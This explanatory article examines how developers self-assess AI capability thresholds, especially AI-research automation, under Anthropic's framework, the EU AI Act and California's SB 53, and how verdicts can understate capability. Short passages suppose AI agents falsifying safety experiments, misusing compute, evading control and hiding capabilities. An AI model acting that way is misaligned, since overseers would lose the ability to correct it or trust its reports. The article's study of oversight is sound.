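# Self-assessed AI capability thresholds and the incentive to under-report

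## What is a self-assessed capability threshold?

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI model triggers a duty for its developer, such as adding a safeguard, notifying a regulator or holding the model back. Several laws and many company policies now contain such thresholds. These thresholds are commonly self-assessed, meaning that the developer runs or chooses the tests and then decides whether its own model has reached the level.

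Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, made one such decision in July 2026. Its frontier framework, which is its published policy on severe risks, includes a threshold for the automation of AI research. Anthropic meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically sped up the company's progress, which Anthropic takes to mean roughly a doubling. On 24 July the company published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which reports the model's tests and places it below the threshold. The main reason was that Anthropic's staff had used the model in their daily work before its release, and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the more senior ones.

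This is not improper, since people who work with a model all day may well know its limits better than any benchmark could show. But they work for the company that would face added safeguards, delays, scrutiny and lost revenue if it declared the threshold reached, and nobody outside the company could repeat their observation. On 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met after all, in a filing for its share offering. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that the company based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. It also noted that the system card for the company's newest released model, dated one day earlier, still put that model below the threshold, which can be true alongside the declaration in the filing.

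### Five links

Any rule of this type has four parts in sequence, and sometimes a fifth: a definition of which ability counts, a test that produces evidence about the model, a verdict on that evidence, a consequence that follows from the verdict, and sometimes an outside check that lets someone other than the developer contradict the verdict. A developer may control some of these parts and not others, so "self-assessed" is a matter of degree.

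Developers have mostly written the definitions themselves, even where regulation applies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies, quotes the relevant legal wording. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers (those with over $500 million in annual revenue) to describe the thresholds they use. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has its signatories define their own risk tiers, provided that the tiers are measurable. Definitions also change. The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy had a threshold at full automation of the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher, but by July 2026 the wording concerned the whole research staff. The 2025 version also had a higher threshold, for dramatic acceleration, so the old and new thresholds don't correspond exactly. Anthropic disclosed the latest change in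 its August *Risk Report* (2026), which has a section on the updated threshold.

Testing a model involves choosing which tasks to use, which version to test, what tools to provide and how long to test it. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Opus 5 in-house.

The verdict depends heavily on the burden of proof, meaning whether the developer must show that a model is below the threshold or may assume so until someone shows otherwise. According to the Opus 5 card, Anthropic found it difficult to say with full confidence whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, so it treated the model as though it could. For AI research, Anthropic had once used "rule-out" tests, which also put the burden on the developer, and a model that failed them was safely below the threshold. Opus 5 beat the top human scores on all but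 two of these tests, so they could no longer rule anything out, and Anthropic based its verdict on staff experience and internal measures.

Either a legislature or the company sets the consequences of reaching a threshold. OpenAI's framework, for example, requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches its "High" level, and during development for one that reaches "Critical". A company can change the consequences it sets itself, but not those set by statute.

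Outside reviewers can challenge a developer's assessment. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's February 2026 argument that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim, though the risk may still have been low. But the developer often keeps some control over outside review too. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the company's case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For a much deeper investigation, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic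 gave the evaluators access to extensive private data, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its conclusions and disclose that redactions had occurred, but readers have to take most of its reasons on trust.

### What a threshold can measure

Some thresholds are not based on capability. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The California and New York laws use annual revenue to decide which companies have the heaviest duties. A rule can also require a report after an incident, such as a break-in by an AI agent.

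Training compute is easy to check because it is calculated from quantities that leave records. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 40% of their peak speed for 100 days. The total is about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. An inspector with the purchase records and the cluster's logs would get a similar figure. If the developer reported only 30% utilisation, the total would still be 2.6 × 10²⁵, well over the EU's threshold. Some bookkeeping questions are open to dispute, such as whether to count compute used to generate training data. Revenue is even easier to check, since accountants and tax authorities already check it for other reasons.

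Training compute and revenue are only proxies for danger. A model can become more capable through better methods with no increase in training compute, and a company with modest revenue can train a dangerous model. Incidents are closer to the harm itself, and an outside victim can report one that the developer would rather not mention. But incidents come too late to prevent that harm, and one on a developer's own servers may have no outside witness.

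The rules target capability, which cannot be measured directly. A model that passes a test has the ability, but one that fails might pass on another try or with different instructions or tools. In one experiment described in the Opus 5 card, Anthropic asked models to plan and run a 24-hour, $10,000 campaign to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target but not to a near-identical one. An earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, delivered all 30. Of two runs with an early version of Opus 5, one produced 17 unranked designs and the other produced none and went silent for its last eight hours. Anthropic cites this as evidence that Opus 5 is weaker at such work, despite similar or slightly better scores on the automated biology tests. That may be right, but the comparison rests on only three runs, and a different setup might have kept Opus 5 out of the self-checking loops in which it got stuck.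 To settle the matter, an inspector would need the model, the computing budget and people skilled at getting the most out of the model, not just a set of invoices.

### Automating AI research

The threshold that matters most here concerns a model's ability to do AI research or speed it up. Companies call it "AI R&D", "AI self-improvement" or "ML R&D". At the low end of this ability, a person decides what to build and the model writes the code. Further up, the model completes a task that would take an engineer several days. At the top, it chooses the research questions, runs the experiments and trains its successor without people.

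Companies have set their thresholds at different points in this range. In the policies that *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* collected in December 2025, OpenAI's "High" level corresponds to giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Google DeepMind set its automation level at a model that can do the work of any team improving AI at Google, at roughly comparable cost. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposed a more practical test. Under this test, AI agents automate most of a laboratory's research and engineering once the laboratory would lose more productivity without them than by laying off half its engineers and researchers.

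Thresholds on the pace of progress raise a separate difficulty, because speeding up staff does not speed up progress by the same factor. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, makes a rough estimate of the difference in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). In her model, capability depends on better methods and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Methods in turn depend on researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If these matter equally, the rate of improvement in methods is proportional to the square root of labour, so labour must speed up by a factor of four to nine, before accounting for good ideas getting harder to find. The result is sensitive to the assumption of equal weighting. On this estimate, though, a company's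 engineers could honestly report working three times as fast while the company remained below a threshold set at doubled progress.

Clymer and colleagues give two kinds of reason to treat this as a danger. The first is that oversight weakens. As agents take over the work, fewer people understand how a model was made, and an agent with bad goals could falsify a safety experiment or use the company's chips for an unapproved project. The second is speed. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a loop in which a better model does more of the research, so the next one arrives sooner and does more still. In this loop, each round leaves less time to verify that a model is safe before it helps build its successor, and safeguards and governments fall behind. Clymer and colleagues call the mechanisms for very rapid improvement speculative and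 allow that it may never happen, but the worry about oversight doesn't depend on it.

Most of this happens through internal use, where a developer runs a model inside the company before release or without ever releasing it. Clymer and colleagues noted in April 2025 that the American and British government institutes assessed models only before external release and had no way to track those used inside companies. By late 2026, METR had found that AI was driving most of a rough doubling in Anthropic's pace of improvement, and the models responsible were unreleased, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Human researchers remained in control and used the models mainly as research assistants. Outsiders who doubt a verdict about biology can at least query the released model, but those who doubt a verdict about research automation may have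 no access to the model or to the company's records of how fast its research is going.

### Understatement and honest error

Understatement is a verdict or report that puts a model's capability lower than the developer's evidence supports. It can take five forms (the examples are invented):

- False statement: internal surveys show that staff work four times as fast with the model, and the developer publishes "a modest improvement".
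- Choice of tests: the developer gives the model one hour and no tools, though its engineers routinely let it run overnight with both.
- Choice of definition: the developer counts research as automated only if no person ever looks at a result, a condition that its own managers would never permit.
- Delay: the assessment stays "in progress" for four months while hundreds of engineers use the model.
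- Not testing: the developer skips an expensive trial because it expects the model to do well.

Only the false statement requires anyone to lie. The other forms can leave every published sentence accurate, and each can also happen for innocent reasons. For example, Anthropic skipped trials with human participants in its biological testing of Opus 5, explaining that the model did not go beyond what Mythos 5 could already do. This is a sensible use of a limited budget, but the reasoning is slightly circular, since the trials might have shown otherwise. Because Anthropic disclosed the omission and its reason, readers can decide how much to discount the conclusion.

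A verdict that turns out false is an honest error if it fairly reflected what the developer knew at the time, including what its staff saw in daily use, and an understatement if it was lower than that evidence supported. Anthropic describes getting the most scientific help out of a model as error-prone even for experts. Honest errors need not balance out, because it is much easier to miss an ability in testing than to find one that isn't there. A run of verdicts that all prove too low is therefore weaker evidence of bad faith than it looks.

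Self-assessment is harder still when a model is close to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the models Anthropic had by 15 July were already over the research threshold. Yet Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and at Anthropic leaned towards thinking they were not. When informed people with access to the private data are split like this, a judgement that a model is below the threshold can be mistaken without being dishonest.

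### Motive, room and conduct

The suspicion that developers under-report bundles together three claims, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

The claim about motive is that a developer sometimes gains by judging its model below a threshold, depending on how the burden of crossing compares with the expected loss from a wrong verdict. This is less obvious than it sounds, because companies also like to look capable and some accept burdens that no threshold has forced on them. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen safety and security, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory independent testing.

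The claim about room to under-report is that the rules let a developer act on such a motive. One can test this largely by reading the rules step by step to see who writes the definition, who runs the test and who may see the results.

The claim about conduct is that some developer has actually understated its model's capabilities. Proving this requires comparing what the company knew with what it published, not just showing that it had a motive or that the rule was loose. Usually only the company has a record of what it knew.

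## How much does the EU AI Act leave to the provider's own judgement?

The EU AI Act gives a provider, meaning a company that develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the EU market, little say over whether the model falls in the systemic-risk category, which depends mainly on training compute. If it does, the provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The provider has much more say over how it meets these duties. A model's ability to automate AI research matters only at this stage, through a voluntary code under which each company sets its own thresholds.

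### Who decides that a model poses systemic risk

*Article 51*, in the European Commission's official online text current to 27 July 2026, classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk in either of two cases. The first is that the model has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The second is that the Commission, the EU's executive body, decides that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because the most advanced models keep changing, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations has high-impact capabilities unless someone shows otherwise. The Commission can change that number or add benchmarks as the technology develops.

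Without the presumption, this would be a self-assessed capability threshold, because each provider would have to compare its own model with the most advanced ones. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) mostly avoid this by making compute the only trigger for notification until the Commission adopts others. So a provider whose model matches the most advanced ones but was trained with only 8 × 10²⁴ operations doesn't have to notify the Commission, which would have to find the model itself. The Act's wording is arguably broader, since it ties notification to high-impact capabilities, however the provider achieved them. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

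The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan their computing budgets well before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before they start, and the duty to notify can arise before the model exists. In the notification, the provider gives the compute to two significant figures and explains how it reached that figure. The provider measures the compute at this step but doesn't decide what follows from the result, because the Act bases the consequence on the amount of compute.

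### A model estimated just below the line

A provider can estimate training compute either by tracking how many chips it used and for how long, or by calculating from the model's architecture how many operations the training required. The law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) says that either method must be accurate to within 30% and that the provider must keep records of how it made the estimate. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the 30% is relative to the figure the provider reports. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* says that the total includes compute used outside the main training run, such as for fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data.

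Suppose a provider plans to run 4,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 40% of their peak speed for 65 days. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the total is

4,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 65 × 86,400 ≈ 9.0 × 10²⁴ operations.

The total can be checked using the model's size and the amount of training data. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or fragment of a word) in the data. If the model has 150 billion parameters and is trained on 10 trillion tokens, the total is again 9.0 × 10²⁴ operations.

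An estimate of 9 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations is 10% below the Act's training compute threshold of 10²⁵. But if the estimate can be off by 30% in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵. With that margin of error, any model with an estimate above about 7.7 × 10²⁴ could be over the threshold. Assuming that the chips ran at 45% of peak speed rather than 40% would raise the estimate itself to 1.01 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold.

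The 30% margin sets how accurate the estimate must be and doesn't raise the threshold. The Commission tells providers whose estimate is below the threshold to keep monitoring their actual and expected compute throughout the model's life. If the provider in this example later decides to fine-tune the model using another 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, the total will reach 1.02 × 10²⁵, and the two-week notification period starts when the provider knows this. A low estimate made in good faith therefore delays notification at most.

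The Act still leaves some room for abuse, because a provider that stays below the threshold files nothing, and the Commission sees the calculation only if it asks. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses how hard it is to verify both declared and undeclared training runs. I doubt this matters much for the leading developers, though.

 

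AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) noted that the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations covered every frontier model at the time. A company whose training run used 10²⁶ operations would have to understate that figure tenfold to avoid exceeding the threshold.

### Exceptions and designations

A provider whose model is over the threshold can argue, when it notifies the Commission, that the model is an exception. A company gains here by making its model look weak, but the Commission decides, and it will accept the argument only if it "manifestly" calls the presumption into question. The provider bears the burden of proof and has to submit evidence such as actual or forecast benchmark results. The duties apply in the meantime. The Commission can reverse an acceptance if it later learns that the information was substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading.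 The law firm DLA Piper notes that the argument is difficult to make, because a provider would have to show that various emergent abilities have not appeared and will not. It would be even harder to make for a company that advertises its model as the best in the world.

A provider can't avoid the Act's systemic-risk rules by pointing to its safeguards. If it concedes that its model is among the most advanced but says that its filters stop anyone from misusing it, the Commission still considers the model to pose systemic risk, which the provider has to keep assessing and reducing. The filters count later, as part of that work. Otherwise a provider could use its own confidence in its safeguards to escape the rules under which a regulator examines them.

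If a provider over the threshold fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model itself and fine the company. Legally, the duties still date from when the model met the condition. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* explains that these include a model's size, its benchmark results and how widely people use it in the EU. In that case, the duties start when the provider learns of the decision. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

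None of these steps depends on whether a model can automate AI research. Annex XIII says evaluations may consider a model's level of autonomy, but it has no criterion for the ability to do AI research. A model enters the category if its training took enough compute, even if it is useless for research. Below that amount of compute, even a model that could run a whole laboratory enters without dispute only if the Commission designates it.

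### Where AI research automation comes in

Providers of systemic-risk models can show that they meet their duties by following the Code of Practice or by other adequate means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined. The relevant part of the Code is its chapter on safety and security (Future of Life Institute, *Safety & Security Chapter*).

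The chapter lists automated AI research in an appendix, among 14 kinds of capability that could be sources of systemic risk. The same list includes operating autonomously, evading human oversight and self-improvement. Every signatory must assess four risks, which are listed separately: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and the chapter gives "autonomously creating or improving AI models" as one way this could happen. So a signatory has to consider research automation as a possible cause of losing control, but doesn't have to set a separate threshold for it.

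The signatory does have to set thresholds, which the Code calls risk tiers, for loss of control. The tiers must be measurable and defined in terms of capabilities, and at least one must be a tier that the signatory's model has not reached. The signatory must also describe the safeguards each tier would require. The Code doesn't specify where the tiers should be. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, gives an example of a measurable tier for cyber offence: a model that succeeds half the time at challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The template notes that the Code does not prescribe this definition and that developers can choose others.

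This leaves providers a lot of room for judgement. One signatory could set its loss-of-control tier at a model that can do a week of a research engineer's work without supervision, and another could set it at a model that can train its own successor with no people involved. The same model could then be above the first company's tier and far below the second's, even if both companies report honestly.

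The signatory also judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It writes down in advance how it will use its tiers to decide, and justifies the method. It may develop, release or use a model only if it finds the risk acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a process that the signatory repeats, adding safeguards each time, until the risk is acceptable. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, doesn't have to approve the decision before release.

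The Code is stricter about evidence than about definitions. The signatory must add a safety margin that allows for weak testing and for the past accuracy of similar assessments. Its tests must use state-of-the-art methods for drawing out a model's capabilities, and at least match the tools and set-up that it expects people to use. A company that understated a model's capabilities by testing it too briefly or without its usual tools would be breaking this commitment. The signatory must also forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. This could expose some kinds of delay, such as when a company forecasts a crossing for March but says it is still assessing in December.

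### What the AI Office sees

A signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market. The report must justify the finding that the risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also include all relevant test results, explain how the company ran the tests, and provide at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. The company can't redact the AI Office's copy unless national security law requires it. The AI Office therefore sees more than readers of METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic could, although the company still decides which results are relevant.

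The signatory can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it has sent the AI Office an interim version and the Office believes it is acting in good faith. For its most capable released models, the signatory must generally send an update every six months, and sooner if something undermines its reasoning. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

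The AI Office's ability to use all this depends on its staff. When the Code came out in July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the chapter praised the people the office had hired but said there were too few of them. They wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, and complained that nobody there was responsible for following developments at the frontier. They also asked for a dedicated channel for whistleblowers, which could help expose understatement because employees may be the only people who can compare a Model Report with what the company knew.

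### When outsiders must test the model

Signatories must also have independent evaluators test the model before release. "Independent" means the evaluators don't depend on the company financially or operationally, and the company doesn't control their conclusions. They should get enough time and adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests at least 20 business days in most cases.

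One of the two exemptions applies if the company looks for qualified evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and can't find any. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable.

The other, more troubling exemption is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been assessed. To use it, the company must expect no materially different risk scenarios, know of no difference between the models that would materially raise the risk, and show that the new model scores no higher on lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences. The reference model must normally have been through the full process, but models already on the market when the Code came out can also qualify.

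The exemption makes sense as a way to avoid repeating expensive tests on a minor update. But a low score on the company's own benchmarks can remove the outside check that might have shown the score to be too low. The exemption also lifts the duty to give outside evaluators free access after release and, if it applies to every risk, the duty to update the Model Report every six months. Anthropic made this type of comparison when it skipped human trials with Opus 5 on the grounds that the model did not go beyond Mythos 5 in biology. The company must explain its use of the exemption to the AI Office and leave a wide enough margin for measurement error, which provides some protection, but it still makes the initial comparison itself.

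### Models that never leave the company

It is unclear how far the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. Its duties fall on providers that place a model on the EU market, which means supplying it there for distribution or use in the course of business. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, concludes that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market. On that reading, the Act does not cover a model used only to speed up a company's own research in San Francisco, however capable the model is.

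Arguably, a provider can also place a systemic-risk model on the market by using it internally. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that a provider places a model on the market when it builds the model into its own AI system and sells that system or puts it into service. Purely internal processes are exempt if they aren't essential to serving customers and don't affect people's rights. This exception doesn't cover systemic-risk models, which suggests that their internal use can count. But the exception comes from a recital, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which can't override the articles. And while putting a system into service can include a company's own use, the Act's definition covers only use within the EU.

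The Commission's guidelines close part of the gap by treating everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, with duties that begin when the run starts. If a company releases one version and keeps a stronger version from the same run for its researchers, the duties cover both. It is harder to say whether they cover a model from a separate run that the company never releases in the EU. Some of the unreleased models that METR linked to Anthropic's faster progress could be models of this kind.

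The Code refers to a signatory's own use of a model as well as to its release, and signatories commit to lighter tests at various points during development. But the Model Report is due only when the model reaches the market, so a company could use a model internally for months before it had to send the report. The report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop or evaluate other models, and how it plans to use AI to develop the model further over the next six months. The AI Office should therefore learn something about research automation inside the company, but possibly only after much of the research is done.

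### Fines and enforcement

Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines cover intentional and negligent breaches, as well as incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request for information. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. Whether that deters the company from understating its model's capabilities depends on how much it would lose if the model crossed a capability threshold.

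The European Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers, including fines, since 2 August 2026, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Because these powers are new, the Commission has had little time to establish how forcefully it will challenge providers' own risk assessments.

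The Commission will focus on whether companies that adopt the Code adhere to it, according to the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*. A missing notification or a late Model Report would be fairly easy to prove. A lenient definition of loss of control would be harder to punish, because the Code lets the company write the definition, and the Commission would have to argue that the company's justification was inadequate.

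## What do the California and New York laws let developers decide for themselves?

California and New York both use training compute and revenue to decide which companies their frontier AI laws cover, so a developer can't avoid coverage by calling its model weak. Once the law applies, though, the developer writes its own capability thresholds, judges whether its models have reached them, and has a good deal of influence over what the state sees. The state can punish a developer mostly for misleading people or breaking its own policy.

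### Who the California law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A cluster of 10,000 chips that passes the EU's threshold in about a month would take about 290 days to pass California's. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company that uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations on the original run and 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning has a frontier model.

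Unlike the European Commission's guidelines, SB 53 doesn't mention compute that a developer uses to generate synthetic training data. So a small model trained mostly on a bigger model's output might be very good at AI research and still fall below the law's compute threshold.

The heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about each model they release, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the Act's civil penalty applies only to large developers.

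Every year from 2027, California's Department of Technology must review how the Act defines who is covered. One aim of the review is to find definitions that people other than the developer can verify. The Act sets no such aim for the capability thresholds that developers write.

### Thresholds that the developer writes

The Act requires a large frontier developer to publish a frontier framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to tell whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it applies safeguards based on the results. The Act doesn't set the level of these thresholds or prescribe any test. The framework must also describe the developer's approach to using third parties to assess risk, but a developer could presumably satisfy this by describing a very limited role for them.

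"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow meaning here. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
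- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

AI research automation isn't on this list. A model that doubles a company's pace of research matters under SB 53 only if the faster research contributes to one of the listed incidents. For example, the company might build a successor so quickly that nobody notices the successor can evade control. A developer could honestly conclude that research automation poses no catastrophic risk in this sense and set no threshold for it.

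Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have set such thresholds anyway. Once a company includes a threshold in its published framework, the duty to comply probably covers it, although the company might argue that the Act applies only to the parts of a framework that concern catastrophic risk.

The developer can also change its thresholds without anyone's approval. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The Act's wording apparently allows a company to loosen a threshold, release a model under the new version, and explain the change a few weeks later. This would look bad, but it might well be legal as long as the company made no misleading statements in the meantime.

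When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how much third parties were involved. It can do this in a system card. The developer may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe the redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years.

### Does a developer that assesses less have less to send?

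SB 53 covers models that a company uses only internally more clearly than the EU AI Act does. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies, a large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. Because of the word "any", the company can't send only the reassuring assessments, but this clause doesn't require it to do an assessment.

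Suppose two companies use equally capable models to run their research. One assesses the risk each time it gives its staff a new model, four times a year, and sends the state four summaries. The other makes one assessment a year and sends one summary. Both comply with this clause, but the state learns less about the second company because it assesses its risk less often.

Other provisions limit this discretion. The framework must describe how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and how it reviews those assessments when deciding whether to use a model extensively inside the company. A company would break the Act if its framework omitted either point, or if it promised an assessment before each new internal model and then skipped one. A company that told the public it watched these risks closely but hardly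 assessed them could also be making a misleading statement.

These provisions set no minimum for how often or how thoroughly a developer must carry out assessments. The developer decides both, and the law then holds it to what it decided. A developer that wants to send California less can therefore promise less, but it would have to publish a visibly thin framework. The risk to their reputation may be a real deterrent for the companies that get the most public attention, but the statute adds little to it.

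The state also has little power to check a summary that looks too reassuring. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no express power to demand the full assessment or test the model, whereas the EU's AI Office can do both. California's office must review developers' incident reports, but SB 53 doesn't require it to review their internal-use summaries. The law also exempts the summaries from the state's public records law, so outside researchers can't check them for gaps.

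### Does a mistaken but sincere verdict break the law?

SB 53 bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or their management of that risk. It also bans large frontier developers from making such statements about how they implement or comply with their frameworks. At least one of these bans will often cover a published verdict that a model is below a threshold, but neither applies to a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

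Both conditions have to hold. Take three invented companies, each of which announces that its model is below its research automation threshold when the model is in fact above it:

- The first company tested the model carefully and surveyed its staff, and the results pointed the wrong way. Its statement was false but lawful.
- The second believed its own announcement, but its safety team never looked at usage logs showing that the model already did most of the engineers' work. A court could find this unreasonable, in which case sincerity wouldn't save the company.
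- The third had read the logs. It has no defence.

This puts the legal line close to the line between honest error and understatement. It also means that a company can't fully protect itself by staying ignorant, because skipping a test makes it easier to claim good faith but harder to claim that a confident verdict was reasonable. Its safest course would be to say less, for example that it has seen no evidence that the model has reached the threshold. That statement is true however little the company has looked, though it could still mislead readers who assume it looked hard.

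The good-faith exception doesn't cover a developer's duty to comply with its own framework. Suppose a company promises in its framework to add extra security for any model that can replace its engineers. If a model can do this and the company sincerely fails to notice, the company has arguably broken its promise. Its lawyers would prefer to promise extra security once the company's safety committee finds that a model can replace the engineers, because then there is no breach until the committee makes that finding.

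A developer that sincerely and reasonably misjudges its model's capabilities doesn't break the ban on misleading statements. It might break the duty to comply with its own framework, but only if the framework ties safeguards to what the model can actually do. Developers can avoid this by tying the safeguards to their own assessment instead.

Short of lying outright, a developer can understate a model's capabilities in several ways, and SB 53 restricts some more than others. The law covers choosing weak tests if the developer presents the results misleadingly or departs from the tests its framework promised. Using a lenient definition is generally legal if the developer publishes it. It is hard to challenge a developer for delaying or not testing unless its framework sets a timetable or commits it to testing.

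The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The Act doesn't define what counts as one violation, so it is unclear whether a misleading verdict that a company repeats in three documents is one violation or three.

### Employees who know more than the state

To show that a company's assessment was unreasonable, the Attorney General would need to know what the company knew, and employees are the most likely source of that information. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports a concern to the Attorney General, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to address it. The protection applies only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from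 a catastrophic risk.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. They must give each person who files a report monthly updates and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, except with those a report accuses. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons.

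The weak point of SB 53's whistleblower protections is that they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which are certain serious events such as a loss of control that injures someone. This probably includes the people who test models for dangerous capabilities, but not an ordinary engineer who notices that the model now does nearly all of her work. She may have the best evidence about research automation, yet she would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which still applies and protects employees who report violations of SB 53.

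Neither law offers much help to an employee who merely considers a threshold too lenient. Setting such a threshold isn't a violation, so the employee would need reasonable cause to believe that the threshold had led to a specific and substantial danger.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group called The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. The complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) put the model below the company's "High" level for AI self-improvement, but it was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The dispute was over what OpenAI should have done as a result of treating it as High.

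*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports both sides of a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their true capabilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards. If so, OpenAI failed to follow its own framework, which SB 53 had turned from a voluntary policy into a legal duty.

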